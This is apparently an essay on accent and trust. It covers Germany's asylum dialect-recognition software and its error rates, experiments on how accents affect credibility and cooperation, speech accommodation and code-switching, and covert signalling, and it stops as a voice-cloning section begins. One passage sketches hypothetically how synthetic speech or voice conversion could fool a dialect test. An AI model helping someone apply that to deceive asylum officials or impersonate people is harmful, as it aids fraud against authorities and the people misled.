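The 86% figure comes from Tobias Bocklet of the Nuremberg technical university, who has been studying the software since late 2023. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) reports that he told a BAMF event that human experts managed just under 77%. That would be a strong argument for the software, but the university has not published its 2024 evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts heard the same recordings or how long they had. A 30-minute interview gives a human analyst far more to work with than two minutes of picture description.

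When MPs asked how often the software was wrong, the German government replied that there was no "error rate" in the sense they meant, because a result is only one indication among several. A recognition rate of 80% means that one recording in five gets the wrong label. If every applicant in 2022 had told the truth, and the software had done as well in the office as it did in tests, about a fifth of its reports would still have contradicted them. The actual figure was 22%, so we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the software caught any liars. In 2024 the figure was 9%, lower than the error rate in testing. Either the real recordings were easier than the test ones or the office had become more selective about whom it tested. The government also warns that staff enter these results by hand and that the data are of limited reliability.

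If a report contradicts an applicant's claim, the chance that the applicant is lying depends heavily on how many applicants lie. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants are lying and that the software is right about 87% of both liars and truthful applicants. It would contradict about 44 liars and 124 truthful applicants, so roughly three of every four people it contradicted would be honest. If 200 of the 1,000 were lying, a little over a third of those it contradicted would be honest. Both calculations overstate how well the software detects lies, because they assume that liars speak a different dialect from the one they claim.

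Even a perfect dialect recogniser often could not show which country a person comes from. Mrkaja reports a BAMF official's example of Daraa, a Syrian city near the Jordanian border. Germany has protected Syrians as refugees and treated Jordan as safe, but people on both sides of that border speak alike. The software also struggles with people whose speech is mixed. Beck's article for Verfassungsblog singles out people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries on the way to Germany. Their origin is also the hardest for officials to establish by other means, so they are among the most likely to take the test. Critics cited by Riemer and colleagues add that the software does poorly in countries with many local varieties, such as Yemen and Sudan.

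Mark Liberman, a computational linguist, directs the consortium at the University of Pennsylvania that supplied most of the training data. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, he called drawing clear lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless", though he does not specialise in those languages. An adviser to mostly Afghan asylum seekers said that Vietnamese had turned up in some of the reports. Research on Arabic suggests a similar but smaller problem. In *Arab Voices* (2026), automatic labels separated standard Arabic from dialect with close to 100% accuracy on most datasets, but finer labelling still benefited from human checking.

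BAMF defends the software by saying that no official may decide a case on the report alone. Critics say the report may carry more weight in practice, because officials have little training in the software's limits and often little other evidence about where an applicant is from. Applicants also find the report hard to challenge because they cannot see how the software reached its result. Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland joined a pilot project for such software, according to AlgorithmWatch, but Germany is still the only country that uses it routinely.

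### What synthetic speech changes

BAMF refused to release the pictures that applicants describe, on the grounds that people could use them to adapt their answers and deceive the system, according to the refugee organisation PRO ASYL's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026). An applicant who knew the picture could memorise a two-minute description in somebody else's dialect. But the internal instruction also lets applicants talk about a subject of their own choice, which they could prepare without seeing the picture.

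Synthetic speech makes a prepared answer far easier to produce because nobody has to learn the accent. The following cases are hypothetical, based on how the tests work rather than on documented deceptions. Suppose an immigration office let applicants record their speech samples by telephone from home. A Moroccan posing as a Syrian could have a script written in Syrian dialect, turn it into audio and play it over the phone. He could also have asked a Syrian friend to call for him, so unsupervised calls were already open to fraud. But the friend's voice would not match his own at the interview, and an official who compared the two might notice. With voice conversion, the friend could sound like the applicant while keeping his own Syrian accent.

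In Germany, applicants make the call from the office with staff present, which protects the test more than keeping the pictures secret does. An impostor would have to get the audio into the handset while pretending to speak. The software offers little defence because it receives only the sound. Its report has entries for dialects and for "other language", but none for synthetic speech. A human listener might notice a synthetic voice that the software misses. *Arab Voices* found that an automatic measure of sound quality sometimes gave synthetic speech high scores when people rated it lower, because the measure was insensitive to robotic-sounding flaws. A dialect recogniser does a different job, but that job doesn't require it to detect such flaws either. Experts who work from a recording are similarly vulnerable unless they know who made it and who was in the room.

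At a checkpoint, a soldier can watch the driver say *palianytsia*. An accomplice or a language model could tell the driver through an earpiece that the word means a kind of bread, but could not pronounce the soft *ts* for him. An earpiece would help much more with questions about street names, festivals or the local football team, which officials often ask to test a claim of origin. Pronunciation may therefore become more reliable evidence of origin than local knowledge in face-to-face interviews. Over a field radio that advantage disappears, because a text-to-speech system trained on Ukrainian speakers can produce a soft *ts*. A video interview falls somewhere in between, since software can alter a face as well as a voice.

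## What a familiar accent does to trust

An asylum official listens to an accent to work out where the speaker comes from, but in most conversations an accent affects how much the listener likes the speaker, believes them, or is willing to risk on them. Researchers have measured all three, with conflicting results. One reason is that people may favour an accent because it is their own or because it is prestigious, and in several experiments the same accent was both.

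### The same speaker in two accents

A listener who prefers a Yorkshire speaker to a Londoner may just like that person's voice. The matched-guise method controls for this. Researchers record one person reading the same text in two accents or languages they speak fluently, then mix the recordings with other voices so that listeners think they are hearing different people. Any difference in the judgments should then come from the accent or language. Wallace Lambert and his colleagues introduced the method in Montreal in 1960 with bilingual speakers of French and English. French-speaking students rated these speakers as more intelligent and dependable when they spoke English, and as kinder when they spoke French.

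Researchers now usually sort the traits listeners attribute to speakers into two groups, status and solidarity. For example, in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024) counted brilliant, educated, smart, competent and successful as status traits, and friendly, funny, pleasant, honest, sociable and trustworthy as solidarity traits. Standard accents tend to score well on status, but some regional accents match or beat them on solidarity.

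Trust belongs partly to both groups. "Trustworthy" is on the solidarity list, but people also trust a surgeon for her skill, whether or not they would want her as a neighbour. Listeners also lose nothing if they rate a speaker as honest and the speaker turns out to be a liar, so some researchers have asked them to make choices that affect how much money they end up with.

### Games for money

Heblich, Lameli and Riener (2015), in *The Effect of Perceived Regional Accents on Individual Economic Behavior*, recruited participants at the University of Jena, in the eastern German state of Thuringia. Each participant heard a man read a half-minute accident report and then took four short tests, in arithmetic, logic, language and memory. The man had taken the same tests earlier, and participants knew nothing about him except how he spoke. Before each test they chose how to be paid:

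- a fixed 50 cents for each of their own correct answers
- sharing, which paid 50 cents per answer on the average of the two scores
- competing, which paid €1.40 per correct answer if they beat his score and 20 cents if they did not

The speakers were two 23-year-old students, one from Thuringia and one from Bavaria. Each recorded the report in both standard German and his home accent, a matched-guise design. Heblich and colleagues analysed the 167 of 342 participants who had grown up in Thuringia or neighbouring Saxony and whose parents also came from there. Thuringia and Saxony belong to one dialect region, so the Thuringian accent counted as the in-group accent for all 167.

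| What participants heard | Competed | Shared | Took the fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thuringian speaker, standard German | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| Bavarian speaker, standard German | 17% | 26% | 58% |
| Thuringian speaker, home accent | 19% | 26% | 56% |
| Bavarian speaker, home accent | 31% | 26% | 43% |

Participants competed against the Bavarian much more often when he used his own accent. Most of these extra competitors might otherwise have taken the fixed rate. In total, participants shared with the two accented speakers equally often, which does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that people cooperated significantly more with the speaker from their own region.

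This experiment measured confidence more than trust. The speaker's scores were already settled, so he could not let anyone down. Participants who chose to compete were betting that they could do better than him. For each correct answer, competing paid 20 cents plus another €1.20 if the participant won, so on average it paid more than the fixed rate whenever the chance of winning was above one in four. Participants were more willing to compete against the Bavarian accent on the language and logic tests, but not on arithmetic or memory. Heblich and colleagues suggest that they took the accent as a sign of poor verbal ability, which is a judgment about status. Since Bavarian was the only outside accent, we can't tell whether participants thought less of outsiders in general or only of Bavarians.

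In *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust*, Torre, White and colleagues (2023) had listeners play an investment game with a partner who might return less than they put in. In each round, 84 British participants had a notional £8 and could invest any part of it. The investment tripled, and the partner then sent some of it back. The partner was really a computer program with a woman's recorded voice. Generous partners returned between 120% and 240% of the investment, and mean ones between nothing and 120%. Everyone played four games of 20 rounds, each with a different accent: Plymouth, London, Birmingham, or standard southern British, the modern counterpart of RP. Three women recorded each accent, so listeners were comparing different speakers rather than one speaker changing accents.

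Participants invested an average of £4.55 a round with partners who had a standard accent and between £4.14 and £4.26 with partners who had other accents. The gap did not close significantly over the 20 rounds, even though participants saw after every round how much the partner had returned. The partner's generosity affected investment about ten times as much as her accent did. Participants invested £6.14 a round with generous partners and £2.40 with mean ones. A generous partner from Birmingham received as much as a generous partner with the standard accent, but participants invested £2.09 a round with mean partners from Birmingham and £2.72 with mean partners who had the standard accent.

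Sharing the partner's accent made no detectable difference. This is weaker evidence against in-group loyalty than it looks, because many participants did not know which accents they were hearing. More than half came from the south-west of England, where Plymouth is, but only 38% of all participants correctly identified the Plymouth accent, and 1% the London accent. People are unlikely to reward an accent for being local if they don't recognise it as local, although it may still sound comfortably familiar. Torre and colleagues also checked for an effect of shared accent only after the main analysis, and they say it needs a more controlled test.

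### Strangers and classmates

*Familiarity Determines Whether Accent Affects Attitudes and Behaviors of the Listener*, by Cheng, She and colleagues (2024), reports two experiments that compared standard Mandarin with the accent of Henan, a province in central China. The Henan accent differs mainly in its tones, and listeners said they understood both accents almost perfectly. In the first experiment, 26 students from one college class interviewed four candidates for a painting society by video. Two candidates were classmates and two were strangers, and all four were secretly working for the researchers. Each used the standard accent with some interviewers and the Henan accent with others. Interviewers rated their willingness to recruit a stranger at an average of 3.35 out of 5 for the standard accent and 2.77 for the Henan accent. For classmates, the averages were 3.38 and 3.15, a difference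 that could easily be chance.

In the second experiment, 26 other students each talked face to face with four partners for about five minutes and then played a game for real money. Each player had 10 yuan and could put any amount into a common pot, which grew by half before they split it equally. A player got back only 0.75 yuan for each yuan put in, so it made sense to contribute only out of generosity or in the hope that the partner was doing the same. Students put in about 18% less when a stranger had used the Henan accent, but about the same for classmates whichever accent they used. This pattern matches the first experiment, but the amounts can't be right as described, because the paper reports average contributions of 14 to 17 yuan from players who had only 10.

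The students had also been told that the speakers drew lots to decide which accent to use. A Henan accent therefore gave no information about a stranger's education or manners, but the students still rated strangers who used one lower. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people rely less on an accent when they already know where somebody comes from and what they are like, as the students did with their classmates. Every participant spoke standard Mandarin, so the students may have favoured it because it was their own accent or because it is the prestigious official one.

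### A peace proposal in three accents

In some settings a familiar accent can't make the speaker a member of the group. Grant, Shahwan and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict*, played 449 Jewish Israelis a proposal for ending violence and rebuilding security cooperation, and told them it came from a Palestinian delegate. The speaker's Hebrew had a heavy Arabic accent, a mild one or none that participants could detect. They took part in mid-2023, before the Hamas attack of 7 October and the war that followed.

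Participants rated how good the proposal was for Israel at 3.52 out of 7 when the delegate had no detectable accent and 3.12 when he had a heavy one. The rating for the mild accent fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. Participants also rated the heavily accented delegate as less competent (3.82 against 4.35) and less warm (3.54 against 3.94). They rated him as less trustworthy too (3.13 against 3.45), but this gap was not statistically significant. It was nearly as large as the gap in warmth, so the accent may still have affected how trustworthy he seemed.

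Grant and colleagues had considered whether perfect Hebrew from a Palestinian might instead sound manipulative, and found no sign that it did. They conclude that the accent made the delegate seem less competent and warm, which made his proposal seem worse. The statistics fit that explanation, but participants rated the proposal before the delegate, so those who disliked the proposal may have rated him lower because of it. Only two speakers recorded each accent, so their individual voices may also have contributed to the difference.

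### Do people believe a foreign accent less?

Trusting a speaker can also mean believing what they say. The best-known experiment on this is in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (Lev-Ari and Keysar, 2010). In it, 28 Americans heard 45 trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", recorded by three native speakers of English, three people with mild foreign accents and three with heavy ones. They rated each statement by marking a 14-centimetre line that ran from definitely false to definitely true. The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading the experimenter's statements, because they had first recorded some themselves in the same way.

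On average, listeners placed native speakers' statements 7.59 cm along the line, those in a mild accent at 6.95 cm and those in a heavy accent at 6.84 cm. The drop is about 5% of the line's length. It put the accented statements almost exactly in the middle, meaning that listeners judged them about as likely to be true as false.

Lev-Ari and Keysar attribute the lower ratings of accented speech to the effort of understanding it. People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to take in, such as when the print is easy to read, and they may mistake the strain of following an accent for doubt about the content. In a second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar told 27 people that the study was about whether speech that is hard to understand is less believable. These listeners rated mildly accented statements as highly as native ones but still rated heavily accented ones lower.

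Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating the result. The table gives the average truth ratings from some of these experiments. For Frances and colleagues, it uses only the ratings of true statements, and for Lorenzoni and colleagues, only those of statements heard for the first time.

| Experiment | Listeners | Scale | Native or local accent | Other accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, first experiment | 28 | 0–14 | 7.59 | 6.95 mild, 6.84 heavy |
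| Lev-Ari and Keysar, listeners warned | 27 | 0–14 | 7.47 | 7.52 mild, 6.90 heavy |
| Souza and Markman | 65 | 1–10 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Frances and colleagues | 25 | 1–9 | 5.14 | 5.09 |
| Lorenzoni and colleagues | 60 | 1–6 | 3.58 | 3.50 |

*Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments* (Souza and Markman, 2013) is the most direct challenge. Souza and Markman used nearly the same procedure with students in Texas and found that Brazilian and Korean accents did not affect how much listeners believed the statements. They also tested the proposed cause by adding background noise to a native speaker's recordings. The noise made the statements harder to understand but no less believable. In a third experiment, 60 students listened to product reviews and estimated what each product should cost. Reviews in a foreign accent were clearly harder to follow,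 but they influenced the estimates as much as reviews by native speakers did.

In *On the effects of regional accents on memory and credibility*, Frances, Costa and Baus tested whether a native accent from elsewhere lowers belief in what a speaker says. They played listeners in Barcelona statements in the local accent and in accents from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Cuba and Peru. The listeners could easily tell the accents apart and believed them equally. The Latin American accents were easy to understand and reasonably prestigious, so this is good evidence that being an outsider does not by itself make a speaker less believable. Listeners might be less likely to believe speakers whose regional accent they look down on.

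Lorenzoni and colleagues used 20 native speakers of Italian and 20 foreign speakers from 16 countries, and each participant heard only one group. Participants believed the two groups almost equally. A separate group of 109 people rated the same voices and scored the foreign ones lower on 8 of 11 traits, including competence, honesty and trustworthiness. These ratings did not help predict which statements the main participants believed. People can apparently think a speaker sounds less honest and still believe their statements about topics such as leprosy or butterflies, although nobody made both judgments.

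The disagreement has several likely causes. Lev-Ari and Keysar used only three speakers for each accent type, and their statistical analysis allowed for differences between listeners and between statements but not between speakers. The effect may have come partly from those particular voices. The task also makes a small effect easy to miss, because most people have no idea whether ants sleep and answer near the middle of the scale whoever is speaking.

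Some accents may also be too easy to understand to make listeners doubt a statement. In 2021 Lev-Ari and Katarzyna Boduch-Grabka reported that listeners found statements in a Polish accent less believable, and that the difference shrank once they had got used to the accent. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust in What Nonnative Speakers Say*, lists a 2024 attempt by Barlow and colleagues to repeat this as a failure. But the accent did not impair comprehension in that attempt either, so, as the replicators pointed out, their result does not contradict the idea that difficulty causes disbelief. Souza and Markman's results are harder to explain this way, because their listeners did find the speech difficult.

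Listeners may also give foreigners the benefit of the doubt. In an earlier experiment from the same Italian laboratory, *Pragmatic and knowledge range lenience towards foreigners* (Lorenzoni, Pagliarini and colleagues, 2022), participants read statements attributed to either a native or a foreign speaker, so no accent made them harder to follow. They judged the foreigner's statements more likely to be true, perhaps because people expect a foreigner to know things they don't. In speech, this leniency could offset some of the loss of credibility from an accent. In Kuyucu's (2025) master's thesis, *Telaffuzda Kaybolmak*, listeners rated speakers with non-standard accents as less competent but, unexpectedly, more truthful, apparently because they sounded warmer.

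### Synthetic voices from Yorkshire

Listeners also rate different accents highest for warmth and for competence when they know that no human is speaking. For *AI-ccent judgements* (2026), Liu, Bradshaw and Chodroff told 20 British and 20 American listeners that all the voices they would hear were AI-generated. The 16 voices, made with ElevenLabs software, were two male and two female voices for each of four accents: Yorkshire, standard southern British, general American and southern American. Listeners scored them from 1 to 6 on several qualities, including how human they sounded. They rated the Yorkshire voices as the most trustworthy and the standard British voices as the most professional.

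Yorkshire was not the American listeners' own accent, and probably not that of most of the British ones, so they seem to have been responding to Yorkshire's reputation or to a general impression of friendliness. Torre and colleagues' participants, by contrast, rated the standard accent as the most trustworthy in a questionnaire after the game. But the regional accents in that study came from Plymouth and two big cities, not Yorkshire, and British listeners have tended to rate big-city accents as less friendly and trustworthy than rural ones. Whether a standard accent is rated highest may therefore depend on which regional accents it is compared with. With only four voices per accent, the quality of particular synthetic voices could also have affected the scores.

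### Shared accents and prestigious accents

How much listeners like a speaker depends more on solidarity than on prestige. The clearest example of a shared accent making a speaker more likeable comes from the Chicago five- and six-year-olds, who usually chose the speaker with an American accent as a friend. Adults also warm to accents they do not share, such as Yorkshire, if they associate them with friendly people. A prestigious accent makes a speaker sound capable, but not necessarily likeable.

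A speaker's accent has little effect on whether listeners believe a plain factual statement. In Barcelona, native accents from elsewhere did not make statements less believable, and the penalty for foreign accents is small where it appears at all. But these experiments used trivia, and listeners knew that the speakers were reading from a script and had nothing to gain from being believed. They had no reason to ask whether the speaker was honest. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about cases where listeners do have a reason, such as when a stranger says that their bank account is at risk.

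When money is at stake, the evidence favours a prestigious accent over a shared one. Torre and colleagues found that the standard accent attracted more investment, while sharing the partner's accent did not. In the German experiment, the closest to a direct comparison of the two, the home accent did no better than standard German, and an accent from another region did worse than both. In games like these, sounding local seems to spare a speaker the distrust that outsiders face, as a standard accent also can, but not to earn any extra trust. The Chinese and Israeli results are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because in both the listeners' own way of speaking was also the standard one.

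A thief who poses as a bank official on the phone has to seem competent, so a standard accent might serve him as well as a local one. Accent probably also matters more on such a call than it did in the investment game, where participants had 20 rounds to see how their partner behaved. The person he calls may have to decide whether to trust him before she has seen him do anything.

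## Adjusting and switching speech in conversation

Most experiments on accent and trust use recordings, so the speaker cannot react to the listener. In conversation, people adjust how they speak, often without noticing. A Newcastle man who has lived in London for years may sound more like a Tynesider two minutes into a call with his aunt than he did with a customer just before it. An impostor copying that change would have to know when to make it, as well as how to produce the sounds.

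### Moving closer and moving away

Social psychologists call such changes accommodation. Speakers converge when they become more like the other person and diverge when they become less like them. Howard Giles began developing a theory of accommodation in the early 1970s, mainly to explain shifts in accent and language. Researchers have since applied it to gestures, clothing, e-mail and conversations with machines (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025, *Communication Accommodation Theory*).

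Speakers can also keep their usual style whoever is listening (maintenance), or adjust too far, usually towards a stereotype of the listener (over-accommodation). The table draws mainly on *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007).

| Adjustment | Usual motive | What the listener is likely to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | To win approval or make communication easier | The speaker is friendly and cooperative |
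| Divergence | To stress membership of another group, or to keep a distance | The speaker is cold or hostile, though fellow members may approve |
| Maintenance | To hold on to an identity, or no motive because the speaker has not noticed a difference | The speaker does not care about the listener's approval |
| Over-accommodation | To help or please somebody the speaker has stereotyped | The speaker is patronising |

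These inferences change if the listener sees another reason for the speaker's behaviour. Giles and Ogay say that listeners consider whether the speaker is able to adjust, how much effort adjusting took, and whether outside pressure explains the behaviour. For example, people forgive a recently bereaved colleague who makes no effort to match their cheerful tone.

Convergence can make people more willing to help. In an experiment by Buller and Aune, a man asked slow and fast talkers for help. Those he addressed at their own speed found him warmer and were more likely to agree. He could do this without a local accent, as long as he noticed how fast the other person spoke.

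Speakers often adjust to the way they expect others to talk instead of the way others actually talk. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe conversations between people of higher and lower status who sounded much alike at the start. The lower-status speakers began to talk faster and in a more standard accent because they assumed their partners talked that way. The higher-status speakers did the opposite, so their speech became less alike even though each was trying to match the other. Stereotypes also led some nurses to use baby talk with elderly residents, whatever the residents' abilities. Residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning, but some much frailer ones found it comforting.

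### A Welsh class and a rude question

The best-known demonstration of divergence is in *The language of intergroup distinctiveness* (Bourhis and Giles, 1977). The participants were Welsh people who were learning Welsh and cared strongly about the language and about being Welsh. During a weekly class in a language laboratory, they agreed to help with a survey about ways of learning a second language. Each sat in a booth and answered questions in English from a man with a very English accent. At one point he asked why they were learning a "dying language with a dismal future".

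The learners answered that question in broader Welsh accents than they had used for an earlier, neutral question, and some added Welsh words and phrases. One woman was silent for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

Someone who heard only a learner's second answer, and not the change in accent, could not have known whether the learner was offended or always spoke that way. A relative or old friend can hear such a change because they know how the person usually sounds. A stranger on the telephone has to learn the speaker's normal style from the call itself, so an impostor can make some mistakes without being noticed.

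A later experiment with Flemish students in Belgium suggests that people do not always diverge when insulted. A French-speaking Belgian questioned the students in English, the usual neutral language between the two groups, and disparaged the Flemish. Only half of them switched to Flemish, and only when the investigator had emphasised that the speaker belonged to the other group and the students had known from the start that he was hostile to Flemish aims. In a follow-up, he asked the offensive question in French, and nearly everyone switched at once. Many students in the first experiment had muttered disapproval while he was talking, so a polite reply in English did not mean they felt friendly.

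### Switching between languages

Bilingual speakers can make a larger and more noticeable adjustment by switching languages. In *Discourse Strategies* (1982), the linguist John Gumperz called the language a minority uses among its own members the "we-code" and the language of the wider society the "they-code". The we-code suggests intimacy and solidarity, while the they-code suggests formality and distance.

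In one of Gumperz's examples, an Indian father was walking through a train with his five-year-old son, who was wandering from side to side. The father told him to keep straight, first in English and then in Hindi. Hindi speakers Gumperz asked generally agreed that reversing the order would change the meaning. Ending in Hindi sounded like a personal appeal, something like "won't you please", while ending in English sounded more like a warning.

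Gumperz did not think that the two labels could predict which language people would use. The linguist Carol Myers-Scotton took up that question in her markedness model, which Winford (2003) summarises in *Code switching in its social contexts*. In this model, each choice of language points to a set of rights and obligations between the people talking, such as those of a clerk and a customer. The expected choice in a given setting is "unmarked" and confirms the usual relationship. An unexpected, or "marked", choice is an attempt to make the relationship closer or more distant.

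### Seven lines in a Nairobi post office

In *Socio-psychological factors or grammatical structure?*, Myers-Scotton gives an exchange between a clerk and a customer that shows a marked choice. The first five of its seven lines are in Swahili, which Kenyans from different ethnic groups commonly use with one another.

In line 1, the clerk asks the customer what he wants, and in line 2 the customer asks for a withdrawal form. Both would expect Swahili in a Nairobi post office, so it tells them almost nothing about each other. In line 3, the clerk asks for the customer's passbook first. In line 4, the customer tries to get the clerk to take his form, still speaking Swahili as a member of the public. The clerk refuses in line 5 because seven days have not passed since the customer's last withdrawal, and as a customer he has no good answer to that.

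In line 6 the customer says in Luo, the language of one of Kenya's larger ethnic groups, "Help, I'm in trouble." He is now appealing to the clerk as a fellow Luo, who may owe him help that a clerk does not owe a customer. In line 7 the clerk replies, also in Luo, "I can help, but don't repeat it." By answering in Luo, the clerk accepts the new relationship. Even a polite reply in Swahili would probably have rejected it. The clerk also takes a risk, because the customer could tell someone about the favour.

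The customer's appeal is three words long in Luo, and anybody could easily memorise it. It worked because of when and with whom he used it. If he had opened in Luo, he might have seemed to expect special treatment before he needed any. He also had to guess that the clerk was Luo, perhaps from a name or an accent. A swindler who knew only those three words could have tried them on the wrong clerk, and even with the right one, he couldn't have answered a question in Luo.

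An unexpected switch can also create distance between speakers. Winford describes a Nairobi bus conductor who asks a passenger in Swahili whether he has paid and, getting no answer, asks where he is going. When the passenger finally names his stop, the conductor switches to English to tell him to speak up in future. English gives the conductor an air of authority.

### The local rules of mixing

To switch languages in a way that signals belonging, a speaker has to know what local people expect, which fluency in both languages doesn't teach. Auer points out in *The Social Meaning of Bilingual Talk* that almost all Luxembourgers speak Luxembourgish as their first language and are fluent in French, yet rarely mix the two. Many second- and third-generation Turkish Germans routinely mix Turkish and German, and would find it odd to speak only Turkish among themselves. A foreign agent who had learned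 perfect Turkish and German but kept them apart could stand out in such a group.

Moldova and Estonia were both part of the Soviet Union, but switching to Russian can mean different things in the two countries. In a shop in Chişinău, the capital of Moldova, an assistant serving one customer in Romanian changed to Russian when another customer asked for light bulbs in Russian. Auer explains that when he wrote, people in Moldova generally spoke Russian in public if anyone present wished to, so the assistant was only following custom. Estonia no longer had that custom, so an Estonian customer who switched to Russian for a market trader was being courteous. The trader, who knew little Estonian, returned the courtesy by using Estonian words for noodles and nuts in her Russian sentences. Her grammar was wrong by Estonian standards, but Estonians tend to welcome such mixing as a sign of goodwill.

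Auer thinks that neither Gumperz's distinction nor Myers-Scotton's model can account for every switch, because people have to interpret each one in the context of its conversation. Nobody can therefore draw up a list of correct answers, which makes switching hard to use as a test of membership and hard for an outsider to prepare for.

Sometimes a speaker switches languages so readily that the switching gives no clue about their own group. Winford describes a call to a hospital appointments desk in Quebec, where English and French speakers have long competed over which language to use in public. The clerk answers in English, then follows the patient into French, back to English, and into French again. When the patient finally asks whether the clerk is French or English, the clerk replies, in French, that it doesn't matter and that the answer is neither. Software that always matched the caller's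 language would give no clue either.

### Using somebody else's language

People also switch into varieties that belong to groups of which they are not accepted members. In *Language crossing and the problematisation of ethnicity and socialisation*, Rampton calls this crossing. He studied 11- to 16-year-olds in an English neighbourhood where many families had roots in the Indian subcontinent. White and black youngsters used bits of Punjabi, white and Punjabi youngsters used Caribbean Creole, and all of them sometimes put on a strong Indian accent in English.

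*Everyday antiracism in ethnolinguistic crossing and stylisation* (Rampton, 2008) describes a recording of four friends playing badminton at a youth club. Peter, who is white, calls out "one nil" in an Indian accent, and nobody objects, although one of his opponents, Imran, is of Pakistani descent. During games, the friends used this voice to announce scores and praise good shots. Outside games, Punjabi youngsters used it to tell people off for pushing into queues or wearing odd clothes, drawing on an old colonial stereotype of the bumbling Indian clerk. White and black youngsters hardly ever aimed that kind of mockery at Punjabi friends, because it would have sounded racist. Some of them did use it to taunt Bangladeshis, the most recent arrivals, as did some Punjabi youngsters.

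Rampton found that youngsters crossed during games, music, jokes and moments of annoyance, when the ordinary rules were relaxed, and that nobody who crossed was claiming to be really black or Asian. This helped make crossing safe. Most white and Asian youngsters avoided Creole, or used little of it, around black friends. Punjabi girls could be cool towards white girls who showed off their knowledge of bhangra, a style of Punjabi music that had become fashionable. A friend who crosses without causing offence therefore gives good evidence of knowing the group well, but no evidence of belonging to it.

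The Punjabi speakers also exposed outsiders by inviting a friend to repeat a Punjabi sentence that turned out to mean something like "I eat shit". A shibboleth test catches outsiders who mispronounce a word, but this trick caught those who agreed to say the sentence, however well they pronounced it.

Using another group's language can even bring people closer within their own group. Auer cites a Fijian host who greeted a visiting relative with a formal "good morning, sir" in Fijian, then switched to Fiji Hindi, the language of the country's large Indian population, to tell him to come and sit down. Everyone present was Fijian, and they all laughed at a joke made at the expense of people who were not there.

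### Phrases that outsiders do not notice

When a customer in Nairobi speaks Luo, everyone in the queue can hear it, but insiders sometimes prefer to recognise one another without outsiders noticing. In *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018) call this covert signalling. They give the example of dog whistles, political phrases that sound ordinary to the public but have a special meaning for some listeners. They think humour may be a much more common form. Many jokes work only for listeners who share some unstated knowledge, so making one shows that the speaker has that knowledge too.

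Smaldino and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when covert signals are better than open ones. In their model, an open signal reaches a share R of the population and shows each person it reaches whether the sender is like them. A covert signal reaches a smaller share r, only among people like the sender, and no one else notices it.

Suppose a person speaks to 100 people, 30 of them similar to her, and that an open signal reaches 80% of listeners (R) while a covert signal reaches 50% of the similar ones (r). If she signals openly, 24 similar people come to like her and 56 others come to dislike her. If she signals covertly, only 15 people come to like her, but nobody dislikes her, provided that people who notice no signal stay neutral. If they instead dislike anyone who has not shown similarity, 85 people dislike her after a covert signal and 76 after an open one, so she would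 do better to speak openly.

Whether open or covert signals work better also depends on how people find partners. In some encounters in the model, people choose their partners, and each partner gains 1 if the two are alike and nothing if they are not. Open signals help here because they attract more similar people and put off dissimilar ones. In other encounters, people are paired by chance, as when a teacher assigns two students to a project. Each then gains 1, minus a penalty if the partner dislikes them and a further penalty if the dislike is mutual. Covert signals do best when people often have to work with whoever is there, when similar people are fairly rare, and when the penalty for being disliked is large.

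In a later experiment, *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (2022), participants chose which tweets from their own political side to share, and they chose a higher proportion of covert ones when the audience included more opponents. This fits the theory, but the participants may have been trying to earn the rewards the experiment offered rather than to express who they were. The results also suggested that covertness is a matter of degree.

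Covert signals protect people better against hostility than against fraud. Smaldino and colleagues assume that the group has already dealt with members who take without giving, so nobody in their model uses a signal to cheat. In practice, a fixed phrase works like a password, and any outsider who learns what it means can say it. Humour is harder to fake, since a new joke has to fit the conversation and draw on knowledge that a fraudster may not have.

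### Mockery, flattery and salesmanship

Adjusting to someone's speech can backfire even if the speaker gets every sound right. Giles and colleagues describe black West Indian immigrants in a British city who thought they were converging on the speech of their white neighbours. In tests, listeners could not tell the immigrants' speech from that of local whites. But their white neighbours did not hear it as friendly, because they were trying to lose that working-class dialect themselves.

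Convergence towards someone of lower status is especially risky. Students may find it condescending when a professor takes up their slang, or think he is making fun of them. Giles and Ogay contrast this with Emperor Hirohito, who toured Japan after its defeat in 1945 and dropped his remote, formal style for a gentle, everyday one. The public overwhelmingly approved and took the change as a sign that he had shared their hardships.

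Listeners may also distrust an outsider who sounds too much like a native speaker. Giles and Ogay cite work on foreign-language learners whose complete fluency made native speakers suspicious. The evidence is mixed, though, since Grant and colleagues found no such suspicion of a Palestinian who spoke unaccented Hebrew.

The bigger problem for a listener is that people converge most when they want something. In Quebec, foremen adjusted their language more to managers than to workers. Before a Senate committee in 1973, John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, matched the formality of four of the senators questioning him, presumably to sound convincing. A study of more than 8,000 exchanges in Taiwanese shops, markets and banks found that salespeople generally converged more to customers than customers did to them. A British travel agent adjusted her pronunciation to suit clients of different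 social classes, so her clients could not have learned from it whether she liked them.

Salespeople need to adjust their speech for only a few minutes, and customers know they are selling. An undercover police officer has to do it for months, among people who are looking for mistakes and do not know what the officer wants. The officer can prepare by learning the group's slang and spending time with people who use it, and after a while may have genuinely picked up the habits. By then the group's members are right that the officer knows their world, but they mistakenly believe the officer is on their side.

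## What voice cloning keeps and loses of an accent

Voice-cloning software often has only one recording of a speaker, a few seconds long. The cloned voice usually sounds like the right person to strangers, but its accent often changes because the recording contains only part of the speaker's accent and the software fills in the rest from other people's speech.

### From a short clip to a new sentence

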